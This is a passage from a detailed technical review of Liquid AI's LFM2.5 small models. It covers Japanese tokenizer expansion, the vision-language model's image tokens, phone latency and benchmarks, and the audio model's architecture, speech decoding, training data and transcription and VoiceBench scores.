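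Liquid AI recommends the model for applications where "cultural and linguistic nuance matter". On JCulture, the test closest to the cultural part of that claim, the model scores 35.8 percent, barely above IBM's Granite, which has no special Japanese version in the comparison. Most JGPQA scores are close to the 25 percent that guessing would give, so that test doesn't help rank the models. Liquid AI advises against using the model for tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

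The June model scored much higher than Instruct on code. The scores are consistent with a set of 164 exercises, of which Instruct would have solved 47, the June model 81, Granite 84 and Qwen 78. For practical purposes, the June model, Granite and Qwen are level.

The Japanese-made rivals do much worse in this table, and the best of them, TinySwallow, averages 28.2. The tool-use scores exaggerate the gap, because those models don't support function calls and Liquid AI had to test them through a substitute. Without those scores, TinySwallow averages 32 and the June model 54.

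### Calling tools in Japanese

Liquid AI published no tool-use scores or instructions with the January model, and vLLM directs developers who want tool calling to the June version, which uses the same call format as Instruct. In the Japanese version of the company's recruiting example, the function's description and the conversation are in Japanese, but the function's name and arguments are in English letters.

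The scores show little benefit from the Japanese training here. The June model beats Instruct by less than 2 points and trails Qwen and Granite. A developer whose app depends mainly on tool calls has little reason to prefer it to Qwen3-1.7B, unless memory is tight or the app must also follow detailed instructions in conversation.

### A larger vocabulary for the larger models

The old vocabulary handled languages outside LFM2's original eight far worse than Japanese. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, which announced the 8B model in May, reports an average of 0.67 Thai characters per token, meaning the tokenizer was splitting single characters into pieces. Liquid AI expanded the vocabulary from 65,536 to 128,000 tokens for the 8B model. The 24B model also has the larger vocabulary, and LFM2.5-2.6B appears to as well, judging by the token numbers in *LFM2.5 2.6B JP*, a Japanese fine-tune of that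 model that a user posted on Hugging Face.

A new vocabulary would normally mean pretraining again, because a model's vectors belong to particular tokens. Smith and colleagues avoided this in four steps:

1. They kept the old rules for joining pieces and continued the search for common pairs on multilingual text. Every new token therefore splits exactly into old ones.
2. They gave each new token the average of its old tokens' vectors. If two old tokens had 0.2 and 0.6 in one position, the new token started with 0.4 there.
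3. They trained only the new vectors, on 600 billion tokens.
4. They trained the whole model on another 400 billion tokens of balanced multilingual text.

The model's average score on eight tests fell from 44.7 to 38.9 percent when the vocabulary changed, then rose to 43.7 after the third step and 48.3 after the fourth. The extra training alone may explain the final gain over the original.

The balance of languages in the last step was critical. When the team used mostly English text, the model scored 27.0 percent on MATH-500, an English test, against 61.8 with the balanced mixture, and it repeated itself far more often. But its score on MMLU, where it only had to rank four options, was slightly higher than with the balanced mixture. It therefore makes sense to test a model's writing as well as its multiple-choice answers when adapting one of these models to a new language.

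A larger vocabulary saves tokens but makes each one slower to write, because the model has to compare its final vector with twice as many entries. On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip, speed fell from 53 to 48 tokens a second. Multiplying the saving by this cost gives the net change in writing speed:

| Language | Tokens per 1,000 characters, old | Tokens per 1,000 characters, new | Estimated writing speed on the phone |
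|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 1,490 | 441 | 3.6 times |
| Vietnamese | 658 | 302 | 2.4 times |
| Hindi | 1,041 | 472 | 2.2 times |
| Arabic | 447 | 322 | 1.3 times |
| Korean | 605 | 515 | 1.1 times |
| Japanese | 545 | 509 | 0.98 times |
| English | 246 | 242 | 0.91 times |

The token counts are derived from the 8B announcement and the speeds come from Smith and colleagues, who used different text, so the columns don't match exactly. Japanese is no faster, and English is 9 percent slower. Liquid AI's *Tokenizer Expansion* presents this as a deliberate trade-off to benefit languages that the old vocabulary served badly. The company stopped at a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens because 256,000 would have cut the phone's speed per token by 37 percent.

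The expansion would suit the 1.2B Japanese model even less. Its vocabulary table would grow from 134 million to 262 million parameters, adding about 100 megabytes to the roughly 700 megabytes a phone reads for every token. Each token would take about 15 percent longer, but Japanese text would need only 7 or 8 percent fewer tokens.

Accuracy also rose most in the neglected languages. On the multiple-choice questions in 42 languages, the 8B base model's score rose from 35.8 to 47.4 percent in Vietnamese and from 32.0 to 39.6 in Hindi, but only from 53.5 to 55.1 in Japanese. The additional training text in those languages probably improved accuracy more than the tokens themselves did.

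### Who uses the Japanese models?

Liquid AI has a subsidiary in Japan and aims the June models at carmakers, manufacturers, robotics, finance, public services and smart devices, according to PR Times. The announcement names no customers. Hugging Face counted 19,988 downloads of the June text model in one month, though one developer or automated system can download a model many times.

Some Japanese tasks may not need a chat model. *LFM JP*, Liquid AI's collection of Japanese models, also includes two LFM2 models with about 350 million parameters each. One translates between English and Japanese, and the other extracts personal data from Japanese text so a company can, for instance, remove names before sharing a document. None of the six LFM3 models released in October is specific to Japanese.

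## What can the vision-language model see, and what does an image cost?

LFM2.5-VL-1.6B turns an image into tokens, which its language model processes along with the prompt's text. It consists of a vision encoder with about 400 million parameters, a small connector, and the 1.2B language model backbone. The encoder is SigLIP2, which Google trained to match images with their captions.

A 512×512-pixel image goes through four steps:

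1. The encoder divides the image into 1,024 patches of 16×16 pixels. Its 27 layers combine information across patches and produce a vector of 1,152 numbers for each one.
2. The connector joins each block of two by two neighbouring patches into one longer vector of 4,608 numbers. This step, called pixel unshuffle, leaves 256 vectors.
3. A small network in the connector maps each vector to 2,048 numbers, the size of the backbone's token vectors.
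4. The backbone reads the 256 image tokens and the user's question as a single sequence.

The second step cuts the backbone's work on the image to a quarter. *LFM2 Technical Report* describes the loss in accuracy as slight. But each token covers 32×32 pixels, so if lines of print on a scanned page are 16 pixels apart, one token has to represent parts of two lines.

This is the design of the previous generation, LFM2-VL. Liquid AI's model card, *LFM2.5-VL-1.6B*, lists the same encoder and treatment of large images, with LFM2.5-1.2B-Base as the new backbone, but doesn't mention the connector. However, litert-community's *LFM2.5-VL-1.6B*, a conversion of the model for phones, also turns a 512×512 image into 256 tokens, as the fourfold cut would.

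### Large images

For a larger image, the software adjusts the proportions slightly and cuts the image into two to ten tiles of 512×512 pixels. It can also add a thumbnail of the whole image to show how the tiles fit together. Each tile uses 256 tokens, so ten tiles and a full thumbnail use 11 × 256 = 2,816 tokens. Eleven such images would nearly fill the model's 32,768-token context.

The table estimates how long a Samsung Galaxy S25's CPU would take to process these tokens. It assumes the backbone processes them as fast as the LFM2-1.2B text model processes text, at 335 tokens a second for short prompts and 222 for prompts of about 4,000 tokens. It doesn't include the encoder's time.

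| Image, in pixels | Tiles | Image tokens | Estimated reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | None | 256 | 0.8 s |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 and a thumbnail | 1,280 | 4–6 s |
| 2,048 × 1,024 | 8 and a thumbnail | 2,290 | 7–10 s |
| Largest number of tiles | 10 and a thumbnail | 2,816 | 8–13 s |

Memory is less of a problem, since 2,816 tokens add only about 35 megabytes to the KV cache. The runtime can keep the image tokens in its cache, so it can answer a second question about the same picture without repeating all the image processing.

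Medium-sized images can lose detail. *VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) reports how many tokens the smaller LFM2.5-VL-450M produces for several image sizes. A 512×1,024 image produced only 242 tokens, fewer than a 512×512 image. The software must have shrunk the larger image instead of splitting it into tiles, which would discard about half of its pixels. If the 1.6B model starts tiling at the same size, a developer who needs to read small print in such an image might get better results by enlarging it first, though it would then produce several times as many tokens.

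### The encoder's share of the wait

On phones, the encoder can take far longer than the backbone. Hashmi and colleagues, who work at Tether and developed a competing model, measured the time from submitting an image to the first word of the answer. These are their results for LFM2.5-VL-450M, in seconds:

| Phone | 512 × 512, CPU | 512 × 512, GPU | 2,048 × 1,024, CPU | 2,048 × 1,024, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
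| iPhone 15 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 38.5 | 4.1 |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra | 7.7 | 5.7 | 70.3 | 43.0 |
| Galaxy S23 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Pixel 9 | 14.9 | 21.9 | 140.3 | 103.8 |

The 450M model's backbone processes about 1,000 tokens a second on a Galaxy S25, so the small image's 256 tokens would take only a quarter of a second. The encoder and the software around it must account for nearly all of the remaining seven seconds.

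Much of that delay seems avoidable. The 450M model's encoder has 86 million parameters and needs roughly 0.2 trillion operations for a 512×512 image. The same chip performs about 0.8 trillion operations a second when reading text with the 1.2B model, so encoding should take well under a second. Hashmi and colleagues attribute the gap between the iPhone and the Android phones largely to llama.cpp, whose GPU code is more mature for Apple's chips. They used a modified version of llama.cpp, so other software may give different times.

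The 1.6B model's encoder is nearly five times as large. If encoding time grew in proportion, one small image would take more than half a minute on the Galaxy's CPU. That is only a projection, but developers should time the whole process on the target phone before promising users quick answers about photos.

litert-community timed the 1.6B model on a Pixel 8a, without the encoder. The prompt was 296 tokens, about the length of one small image and a question. At eight bits per parameter, the first word took 0.8 seconds on the GPU and 5.0 on the CPU. The four-bit version took 1.5 and 8.1 seconds, but then generated text faster. Reproducing the GPU figures requires LiteRT-LM 0.16 or later.

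### What happens with fewer tokens?

Developers can limit the number of tokens per image without retraining the model. Liquid AI's developer guide, *Vision & Audio*, recommends shrinking 12-megapixel camera photos to about 1,024 pixels before sending them to the model. It says the extra detail doesn't help with most tasks.

Liquid AI tested LFM2-VL with progressively smaller token budgets. Accuracy barely fell on general questions about images but fell more on tasks that depend on fine detail. The company published these results only as a chart.

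Hashmi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their own 460M model. They cut the tokens for a 512×512 image from 1,088 to 64, mainly by no longer enlarging small images. Without retraining, the model's score for reading charts fell from 78.7 to 69.4 percent, and its score for reading text in photos fell from 79.3 to 73.3 percent. Its score on questions about scanned documents fell only 0.3 points, perhaps because those images were already large and kept most of their tokens. Training the model with the lower token count brought the chart score back up to 77.4 percent, so developers who plan to use a tight token limit for charts may benefit from fine-tuning with that limit.

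### Training on images

*LFM2 Technical Report* describes three stages of image training for LFM2-VL. The details apply to the 3B model, but Liquid AI trained the smaller ones in a similar way.

| Stage | What Liquid AI trained | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Connector pretraining | Only the connector | Images with captions |
| Multimodal mid-training | The whole model | About 50 billion tokens; text-only data fell from 100% to 30% |
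| Joint fine-tuning | The whole model | About 50 billion tokens in each of several versions, with different mixtures of text and images |

In the first stage, the connector learned to produce vectors that the backbone can use. In the second, Liquid AI lowered the share of text-only data over the first 5 percent of training and then held it at 30 percent, with image data making up the rest. This gradual start turned out to make the first stage unnecessary, but the company kept that stage because it did no harm.

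Liquid AI kept tiling mostly off during the second stage to save computation, then turned it on for the third. There, it also varied the balance of text and images between 5 and 30 percent (presumably the share of text-only examples) to find a compromise between language and vision skills. About 5 percent of the fine-tuning data contained more than one image, and about 70 percent had several turns of conversation. For the 3B model, the company then merged the best versions.

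Liquid AI didn't train the models on examples that mark where an object is, such as with a box drawn around it, and expected them to be weaker at locating things precisely. The models also can't take video directly, though an app can send individual frames.

For LFM2.5-VL-1.6B, Liquid AI has disclosed the new backbone and the areas it worked on, but not the amount or mixture of image data. The gains over LFM2-VL could come from either the backbone or the image training.

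### The January scores

Liquid AI compared the model with its predecessor, with InternVL3.5-1B from Shanghai AI Laboratory and with Apple's FastVLM-1.5B. All scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | LFM2.5-VL-1.6B | LFM2-VL-1.6B | InternVL3.5-1B | FastVLM-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar (general visual reasoning) | 50.67 | 49.87 | 50.27 | 53.13 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 64.84 | 65.75 | 57.12 | 61.56 |
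| MMMU (college subjects) | 40.56 | 39.67 | 41.89 | 38.78 |
| BLINK (perception, often across images) | 48.82 | 44.50 | 44.19 | 43.29 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 62.71 | 58.35 | 60.99 | 23.92 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text in images) | 41.44 | 35.11 | 33.53 | 26.61 |
| MM-IFEval (instructions about images) | 52.29 | 46.35 | 36.17 | 24.99 |
| MMMB (several languages) | 76.96 | 72.13 | 68.93 | 64.84 |
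| MMBench (several languages) | 65.90 | 60.57 | 58.32 | 50.89 |

The model scored 4 to 6 points higher than its predecessor in reading text, comparing images, following instructions and handling other languages, the areas Liquid AI said it had worked on. The scores for LFM2-VL and InternVL match those the company published in December on every test that appears in both tables, so a change of method doesn't explain the gains, though it may explain some of the text model's.

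The three remaining differences are small and could all be due to chance. The loss on RealWorldQA is seven questions if the test has 765, a total consistent with the scores. InternVL's lead on MMMU would be 12 questions out of 900, and FastVLM's lead on MMStar would be 37 out of 1,500.

InternVL has 1.1 billion parameters, about two thirds as many as LFM2.5-VL, so their near tie on MMStar and MMMU is a good result for the smaller model. The choice of tests helps Liquid AI. January's table drops or replaces six of the 12 tests in the company's December comparison. InternVL had beaten LFM2-VL on five of those six, including the first version of OCRBench, where it led by 790 to 729 out of 1,000. Without new scores on these tests, it is unclear whether LFM2.5-VL has caught up.

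FastVLM's score of 23.92 on InfoVQA may partly reflect how it words its answers. When Hashmi and colleagues used a language model instead of strict matching to grade answers, every model they tested scored higher on InfoVQA. LFM2.5-VL-450M gained 5.6 points, while the wordier SmolVLM2 gained 11.4. Liquid AI doesn't mention using a language model as a judge, so a competing model that answered correctly in full sentences could have lost points. This probably doesn't explain the whole 39-point gap.

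### The price in text ability

The vision-language model is much worse at text than Instruct, though the two have backbones of the same size:

| Text test | LFM2.5-VL-1.6B | LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | LFM2-VL-1.6B | LFM2-1.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.89 | 86.23 | 64.26 | 74.89 |
| IFBench | 30.33 | 47.33 | 18.67 | 20.70 |
| MMLU-Pro | 29.61 | 44.35 | 24.92 | 19.71 |
| GPQA | 25.45 | 38.89 | 21.72 | 31.47 |

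Liquid AI names the software it used for the vision scores but gives no method for the vision models' text scores, so it is unclear whether the test methods match. The 14-point gap on IFEval is probably real anyway, because rivals' scores on that test hardly moved when the company changed its methods between December and January. GPQA scores moved a lot, so the 13-point gap on that test is less certain. The vision-language model scores 25.45 percent on GPQA, which is no better than guessing.

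Most of this gap probably comes from differences in later training rather than from learning to handle images. Liquid AI started from Base, so the model never had the reinforcement learning and other later training that made Instruct good at following instructions. The previous generation supports this explanation, since LFM2-VL came within about two points of its text-only counterpart on IFBench and beat it on MMLU-Pro. The large gaps on those two tests appeared only when Liquid AI improved the text model's later training.

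An app that needs both skills can use the vision-language model to transcribe a document and pass the text to Instruct. The two models together take about 2 gigabytes at four bits. But the transcript would lose the page's layout, and Instruct couldn't correct a misread number.

### Outside tests and later models

After converting the 1.6B model for phones, litert-community tested it on five simple images. The converted model identified a colour and read large text correctly, but it misjudged a shape and miscounted three squares. The original model got all five right, though five images are too few to establish an error rate. The converted encoder and connector gave the same output as the originals, so litert-community attributes the errors to how the model interacts with the phone software. It recommends a larger model for counting and fine shapes.

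The most extensive outside comparison covers the 450M model. In 17 tests by Hashmi and colleagues, LFM2.5-VL-450M averaged 59.6 out of 100, ahead of nanoVLM-460M at 54.9 and SmolVLM2-500M at 52.5. Their own model, a further-trained nanoVLM, averaged 62.3 and beat LFM2.5-VL-450M on 16 of the 17 tests. LFM2.5-VL-450M used the least memory of the models they timed, and it got stuck in a doom loop on only two of 395 prompts that called for long answers.

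The 450M model can also mark objects with boxes, according to Interfaze's *LFM2.5 VL 450M*. In August, Liquid AI took this further with a 3B model, for which it used four times as much vision pretraining data as for LFM2-VL-3B and added reinforcement learning. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B* reports these changes from LFM2-VL-3B, in percent:

| Skill | LFM2-VL-3B | LFM2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a described object (RefCOCO) | 57.1 | 87.9 |
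| Finding buttons and other items on a website (ScreenSpot) | 2.5 | 82.2 |
| Answering questions about several images (MuirBench) | 34.9 | 58.3 |
| Counting (CountBenchQA) | 92.2 | 87.3 |
| Average of 28 tests | 57.2 | 69.4 |

The gain in the average is larger than the general improvement, because three of the 28 tests involve finding items on screens, which the older model could hardly do. Without those three, the average rises from 63.4 for the older model to 68.0 for the newer one.

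The larger model has the same weakness in text. It scores 25.8 percent on IFBench, compared with about 60 for the text-only LFM2.5-2.6B. Part of that gap is because the text model reasons before it answers and the vision model doesn't. On a Galaxy S26 Ultra, the 3B model generates 20 tokens a second. In October, Liquid AI replaced SigLIP2 with its own vision encoder for LFM3.

Liquid AI's pages offer demonstrations, such as live webcam captioning in a browser, but name no product that uses LFM2.5-VL. The closest evidence of commercial use comes from Ambarella, which makes chips for cameras and other devices. In Liquid AI's LFM3 announcement, Malhar Palkar, a senior director at Ambarella, said developers can already run LFM2.5-VL models on its chips, but didn't name any customers.

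## How does the audio model listen and speak?

LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B takes in sound much as the vision-language model takes in pictures. An encoder turns speech into vectors, and the 1.2B backbone processes them alongside any text. Unlike the vision model, the audio model also has parts that turn the backbone's output into speech.

In the usual chain of recogniser, language model and synthesiser, each stage depends on the one before it, so the delays add up. *Conversation Coach* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing difficult conversations at work, gives timings for both a chain and a single speech model, using large cloud models. The single model, Amazon's Nova Sonic 2, began to speak after a median of 1.4 seconds. A chain of Amazon's recogniser, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's synthesiser took 4.2 seconds. Some of that gap may come from the choice of language model rather than the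 chain.

A chain also loses the speaker's tone, since a transcript of "fine" looks the same whether the speaker is pleased or furious. A single model can in principle detect the difference, but many make little use of it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with chains built on the same language models. One speech model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching chain. The speech models kept information about tone internally but did not use it, which the paper attributes to training rather than design.

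*AzeroS* (2026) reports that single models did better than chains on AIR-Bench, where emotion and speaking style matter, but that most did significantly worse on VoiceBench, where the words alone are usually enough. Liquid AI's *LFM2-Audio* suggests emotion detection as a use for the previous audio model, but the company's published scores for both generations cover only transcription and answers to spoken questions.

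Chains have practical advantages too. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) points out that developers can replace one component without changing the others, for instance to add a recogniser for another language. In the experiments for *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, chains also did better with background noise, which matters in a car.

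### From sound to vectors

The encoder receives 16,000 sound measurements a second and reduces them in stages, which *LFM2 Technical Report* describes for LFM2-Audio:

| Stage | Output for each second of speech |
|---|---|
| Recording | 16,000 single numbers |
| Spectrogram features | 100 vectors of 128 numbers |
| Convolutions that shorten the sequence | 12.5 vectors of 512 numbers |
| 17 FastConformer layers | 12.5 vectors of 512 numbers |
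| Connector to the backbone | 12.5 vectors of 2,048 numbers |

The spectrogram features record how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands. The software calculates them every 10 milliseconds, over a 25-millisecond window. The encoder's FastConformer layers combine attention with convolutions, so each vector can include information about the surrounding sounds. The encoder has 115 million parameters and comes from canary-180m-flash, an NVIDIA speech recogniser.

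Each vector that reaches the backbone covers 0.08 seconds of audio, so a four-second question takes up 50 positions in the context. The full context of 32,768 positions would hold almost 44 minutes of speech, but that would leave no room for a reply.

These vectors are continuous, so their numbers can take any value. Some other audio models represent incoming sound with codes from a fixed list, the way LFM2.5-Audio represents its output. Liquid AI avoided codes for the input because rounding sound to the nearest code loses detail that could help the model understand it.

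### From vectors to speech

A fixed list of sounds is useful for output because the model can choose from it the way it chooses words. LFM2.5-Audio uses the codes of Mimi, an audio compressor from the French laboratory Kyutai. Eight codes describe each 0.08-second frame. The first mostly captures what the voice is saying, and the other seven add acoustic detail through successively finer corrections. This works roughly like building the number 7.34 from three lists, where the first supplies 7, the next 0.3 and the last 0.04.

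Each code comes from its own list of 2,048, so it takes 11 bits. The speech therefore needs 8 × 11 × 12.5 = 1,100 bits a second. An uncompressed recording with 24,000 16-bit samples a second needs 384,000 bits, about 350 times as many.

The backbone runs once per frame and passes its result to a smaller network, the RQ-Transformer, which picks the frame's eight codes one after another. The RQ-Transformer has 115 million parameters, a tenth as many as the backbone. The model then adds the vectors for the eight codes and feeds the sum back into the backbone as a single position. If the backbone chose every code itself, it would have to run 100 times for each second of speech. The text model generates only 70 tokens a second on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, so the backbone would be too slow to keep up with the speech.

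If time per step is proportional to the number of parameters, the 100 small steps take about as long as ten backbone steps. Adding the 12.5 backbone steps for sound and about six for text gives the equivalent of 29 backbone steps, which would take the Samsung phone 0.4 seconds for each second of speech. That leaves some time for turning the codes into sound.

### Alternating between text and sound

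In conversation, LFM2.5-Audio alternates between writing its reply and speaking it, which Liquid AI calls interleaved generation. It produces six text tokens, then 12 audio frames of 0.08 seconds each (0.96 seconds in total), and repeats. The text acts as a plan for the speech and lets the model use what it learned from written text. The model still produces words before sound, as in a chain, but it can start speaking before it has finished writing the sentence.

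The model generates text well ahead of the matching speech. A 60-token reply is about 45 words, which takes about 18 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. The model finishes the text after ten rounds, when it has produced less than ten seconds of audio, and generates only audio from then on.

If the audio model ran at the text model's speeds on the Samsung phone, it would take about 0.15 seconds to read a four-second question, 0.09 to generate the first six text tokens and 0.03 to generate the first audio frame. The voice would start after roughly a quarter of a second, plus the time for the encoder and the final conversion to sound. For LFM2-Audio, Liquid AI reported an average delay of under 0.1 seconds for a question of the same length, but did not name the device. Neither figure includes the pause before an app decides that the user has finished speaking.

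Delays were longer in a developer's test. *LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B-ONNX (CUDA-clean GQA patch + sampling-capable unrolled depthformer)*, a conversion for NVIDIA GPUs, reports a median of 262 milliseconds to the first sound, compared with 614 for Liquid AI's Python software with the Mimi decoder. The test covered only five spoken prompts, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the decoder because the runtimes also differed.

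In sequential generation, the model produces only text or only audio until it generates a control token that switches to the other. This suits transcription and reading aloud. For transcription, the model generates only text. For reading aloud, it starts with the token that switches to audio and stops at the end of the speech. It can also mix written and spoken passages of any length in one answer.

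### A faster way to turn codes into sound

Mimi's own decoder was too slow on Liquid AI's target devices for the final step, turning the codes into a waveform. *T-Mimi* (2026) attributes the delay on phones to deconvolution layers, which expand a short sequence into a longer one and need a lot of arithmetic that mobile CPUs handle poorly.

Liquid AI replaced the decoder with a small network of 35 million parameters, the detokenizer, which works in four steps:

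1. It turns each frame's eight codes into one vector.
2. It repeats every vector six times, which gives 75 vectors a second.
3. Eight layers, five of gated short convolutions and three of sliding-window attention, process the vectors. For each one, the network predicts the strength and phase of every frequency. The phase sets where each wave is in its cycle.
4. A standard calculation, the inverse Fourier transform, adds the waves together into sound with 24,000 samples a second.

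The network therefore makes 75 predictions for each second of speech and leaves the 24,000 samples to a cheap formula.

Liquid AI trained the detokenizer against two other networks, which learned to tell its output from real recordings. In a million training steps, the detokenizer processed the equivalent of about 10,700 hours of short clips, including repeats. *LFM2 Technical Report* described the design in December, but the earlier audio model still used Mimi to produce sound, according to its model card, Liquid AI's *LFM2-Audio-1.5B*.

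In the launch post, Liquid AI says that the audio model is "8x faster than its predecessor", but the measurement further down covers only the detokenizer, which is eight times as fast as Mimi's decoder at the same precision on a mobile CPU. The backbone is the same size as before and has no such gain. If, hypothetically, Mimi's decoder needed 0.8 seconds for each second of speech and the rest of the model needed 0.4, the total would fall from 1.2 seconds to 0.5, a speed-up of 2.4 times. Speech that used to stutter could then play without gaps. Liquid AI has not published the timings for the complete model needed to calculate the actual speed-up.

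### Sound quality at four bits

Liquid AI also used quantization-aware training to make the detokenizer work at 4-bit precision. During training, the software keeps precise parameters but calculates the output with rounded ones. If the available values are 0.2 and 0.3, a parameter of 0.23 is rounded to 0.2. Training adjusts the precise value, and once it passes 0.25, the detokenizer uses 0.3 instead. The detokenizer therefore learns parameters that still work together after rounding.

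The launch post compares the resulting sound with Mimi's. STOI estimates how intelligible speech is, on a scale up to 1. UTMOS and the two versions of DNSMOS use neural networks to predict how listeners would rate the sound out of 5:

| Decoder and precision | STOI | UTMOS | DNSMOS P.838 | DNSMOS P.808 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 detokenizer, 4-bit | 0.89 | 3.53 | 3.09 | 3.66 |
| Mimi, 32-bit | 0.89 | 3.65 | 3.12 | 3.68 |
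| Mimi, 4-bit | 0.87 | 3.11 | 2.98 | 3.62 |

The new detokenizer scores 0.12 points lower on UTMOS than full-precision Mimi, while Mimi rounded to four bits scores 0.54 lower. This supports Liquid AI's claim of very little quality loss. But the table has no full-precision score for the new detokenizer, so we can't separate the effect of its design from that of its training. Training Mimi to run at four bits might also have reduced its loss.

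All these scores are predictions. The launch post includes sample recordings to compare with ElevenLabs and a larger Qwen model, but no listener ratings. *LFM2.5 Audio 1.5B 8bit*, a version for Apple's MLX software, still offers the old decoder for developers who want slightly better quality.

### Training on speech

Liquid AI has disclosed the training recipe for LFM2-Audio but not what it changed for LFM2.5. According to *liquid audio*, a copy of the company's code page, the new model starts from the stronger LFM2.5-1.2B base.

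For LFM2-Audio, the company first trained only the connector, on transcription, until progress stalled. It then trained the whole model on about 100 billion tokens, of which 62 percent were text, 25 percent outgoing audio frames and 13 percent incoming speech. Further training followed on a similar range of tasks. One pass through the data contained:

| Type of data | Speech in, hours | Speech out, hours | Text tokens |
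|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 69,163 | – | 1.5 billion |
| Reading aloud | – | 90,826 | 2.6 billion |
| Identifying languages | 4,728 | 851 | 175 million |
| Spoken conversation | 72,130 | 234,113 | 4.7 billion |
| Written conversation | – | – | 3.7 billion |

The speech totals about 472,000 hours, or 54 years. Much of the conversation LFM2-Audio learned from is synthetic. Liquid AI produced it by linking open-source language and audio models, partly to convert written training examples into dialogue. The company added pauses, filler words and short responses such as "mm-hmm", and used voice cloning to vary the users' voices and accents.

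During training, an error in the first of the eight codes counted 100 times as much as one in the last, with the weights falling steadily in between. The first code therefore made up almost half of the total audio weight. Liquid AI found that this made the speech sound better, probably because a wrong first code can change a word, while a wrong eighth code only alters a fine detail.

### How well does it transcribe?

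Word error rate counts the words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words actually spoken. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B*, the model card, gives these rates in percent, where lower is better:

| Test | LFM2.5-Audio | LFM2-Audio | Whisper-large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI (meetings) | 15.63 | 15.36 | 15.95 |
| Earnings22 (company earnings calls) | 14.56 | 19.75 | 11.29 |
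| GigaSpeech (podcasts and online video) | 10.47 | 10.63 | 10.02 |
| LibriSpeech clean (audiobooks) | 1.95 | 2.03 | 2.01 |
| LibriSpeech other (harder audiobooks) | 4.30 | 4.39 | 3.91 |
| SPGISpeech (financial calls) | 2.76 | 4.17 | 2.94 |
| TED-LIUM (talks) | 3.47 | 3.56 | 3.86 |
| VoxPopuli (European Parliament) | 7.13 | 9.93 | 9.54 |
| Average | 7.53 | 8.73 | 7.44 |

When transcribing speech, LFM2.5-Audio gets about one word in 13 wrong on average, but one in six in meetings. On average, it is about as accurate as Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's dedicated speech recogniser of similar size, and slightly more accurate than the larger Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which has a word error rate of 7.90%. That is a strong result for a model that also converses.

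The card lists LFM2-Audio's average as 9.38, but its eight scores average 8.73. The improvement is therefore 1.2 points, not 1.85, and almost all of it comes from the two sets of financial calls and the parliamentary speeches.

Speech models with similar average error rates can differ in the mistakes that matter most to an assistant. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 workplace recordings that contain 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths. Whisper-large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had word error rates near 10 percent, but Whisper preserved 87.31 percent of the values and Parakeet preserved 78.81 percent. Zhong and Bezzam give no result for LFM2.5-Audio, so a developer whose app acts on spoken numbers should test the model's accuracy on them separately.

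### How well does it answer?

VoiceBench consists of nine sets of spoken requests that a model answers in text. The first three sets in the table receive a score out of 5 and the rest a percentage. The average, which rescales everything to 100, also includes a ninth set on refusing harmful requests:

| Test | LFM2.5-Audio | LFM2-Audio, January card | LFM2-Audio, December report | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Ultravox with Llama 3.2 1B |
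|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 3.76 | 3.71 | 3.78 | 3.72 | 4.02 |
| CommonEval | 3.53 | 3.49 | 3.48 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| WildVoice | 3.15 | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| SD-QA (facts) | 30.92 | 30.56 | 34.81 | 44.94 | 46.38 |
| MMSU (knowledge) | 33.04 | 31.95 | 33.99 | 55.29 | 29.99 |
| OBQA (school science) | 44.40 | 44.40 | 45.49 | 76.26 | 33.41 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 49.54 | 30.54 | 51.20 | 61.30 | 51.40 |
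| IFEval (instructions) | 28.48 | 31.23 | 30.13 | 32.90 | 43.51 |
| Average of nine | 54.9 | 52.8 | 55.8 | 63.6 | 58.1 |

On the model card, LFM2.5-Audio scores about two points higher than its predecessor on VoiceBench, nearly all because of a 19-point rise on BBH. But the older model's BBH score of 30.54 is probably an error. In the first table for LFM2-Audio, several scores seem to be one column too far to the left. Its near-perfect refusal score appeared under IFEval, and a number close to its later IFEval scores appeared under BBH. Liquid AI later corrected the IFEval entry but kept the BBH one. If the December scores are used instead, the new model is slightly behind the old one, so VoiceBench gives no good evidence that its conversation improved.

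The old launch table also seems to have listed Whisper's transcription scores under Qwen's name, which undermines Liquid AI's claim at the time that LFM2-Audio matched or surpassed Whisper.

LFM2.5-Audio scores about the same as Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on two of the three open-ended chat tests, but far lower on knowledge and school science. Some gap is to be expected, because Qwen's model has about 5 billion parameters in total. Ultravox, which has a backbone of similar size to LFM2.5's, also has a higher average than LFM2.5-Audio. *LFM2 Technical Report* includes Ultravox, but the new card does not. Ultravox can't speak, so an app would have to add a speech synthesiser.

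LFM2.5-Audio's weakest result is in instruction following, where it scores 28.48 on the spoken version of IFEval. The text-only Instruct model scores 86.23 on the written version. The two tests differ, but a gap this wide probably also reflects training, since the audio model, like the vision one, starts from Base and lacks Instruct's later training. A chain of separate models built around Instruct could therefore follow spoken instructions much better. It might not need much more memory, because a recogniser the size of canary-180m-flash is small compared with the language model. The single model makes more sense where a quick, natural exchange matters more than a precise answer.

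### Japanese and later versions

The January model supports only English. In June, Liquid AI released LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B-JP, which supports only Japanese. Its interleaved mode produces nine audio frames instead of 12 after every six text tokens, because the tokenizer divides the two languages differently. Each round therefore lasts 0.72 seconds.

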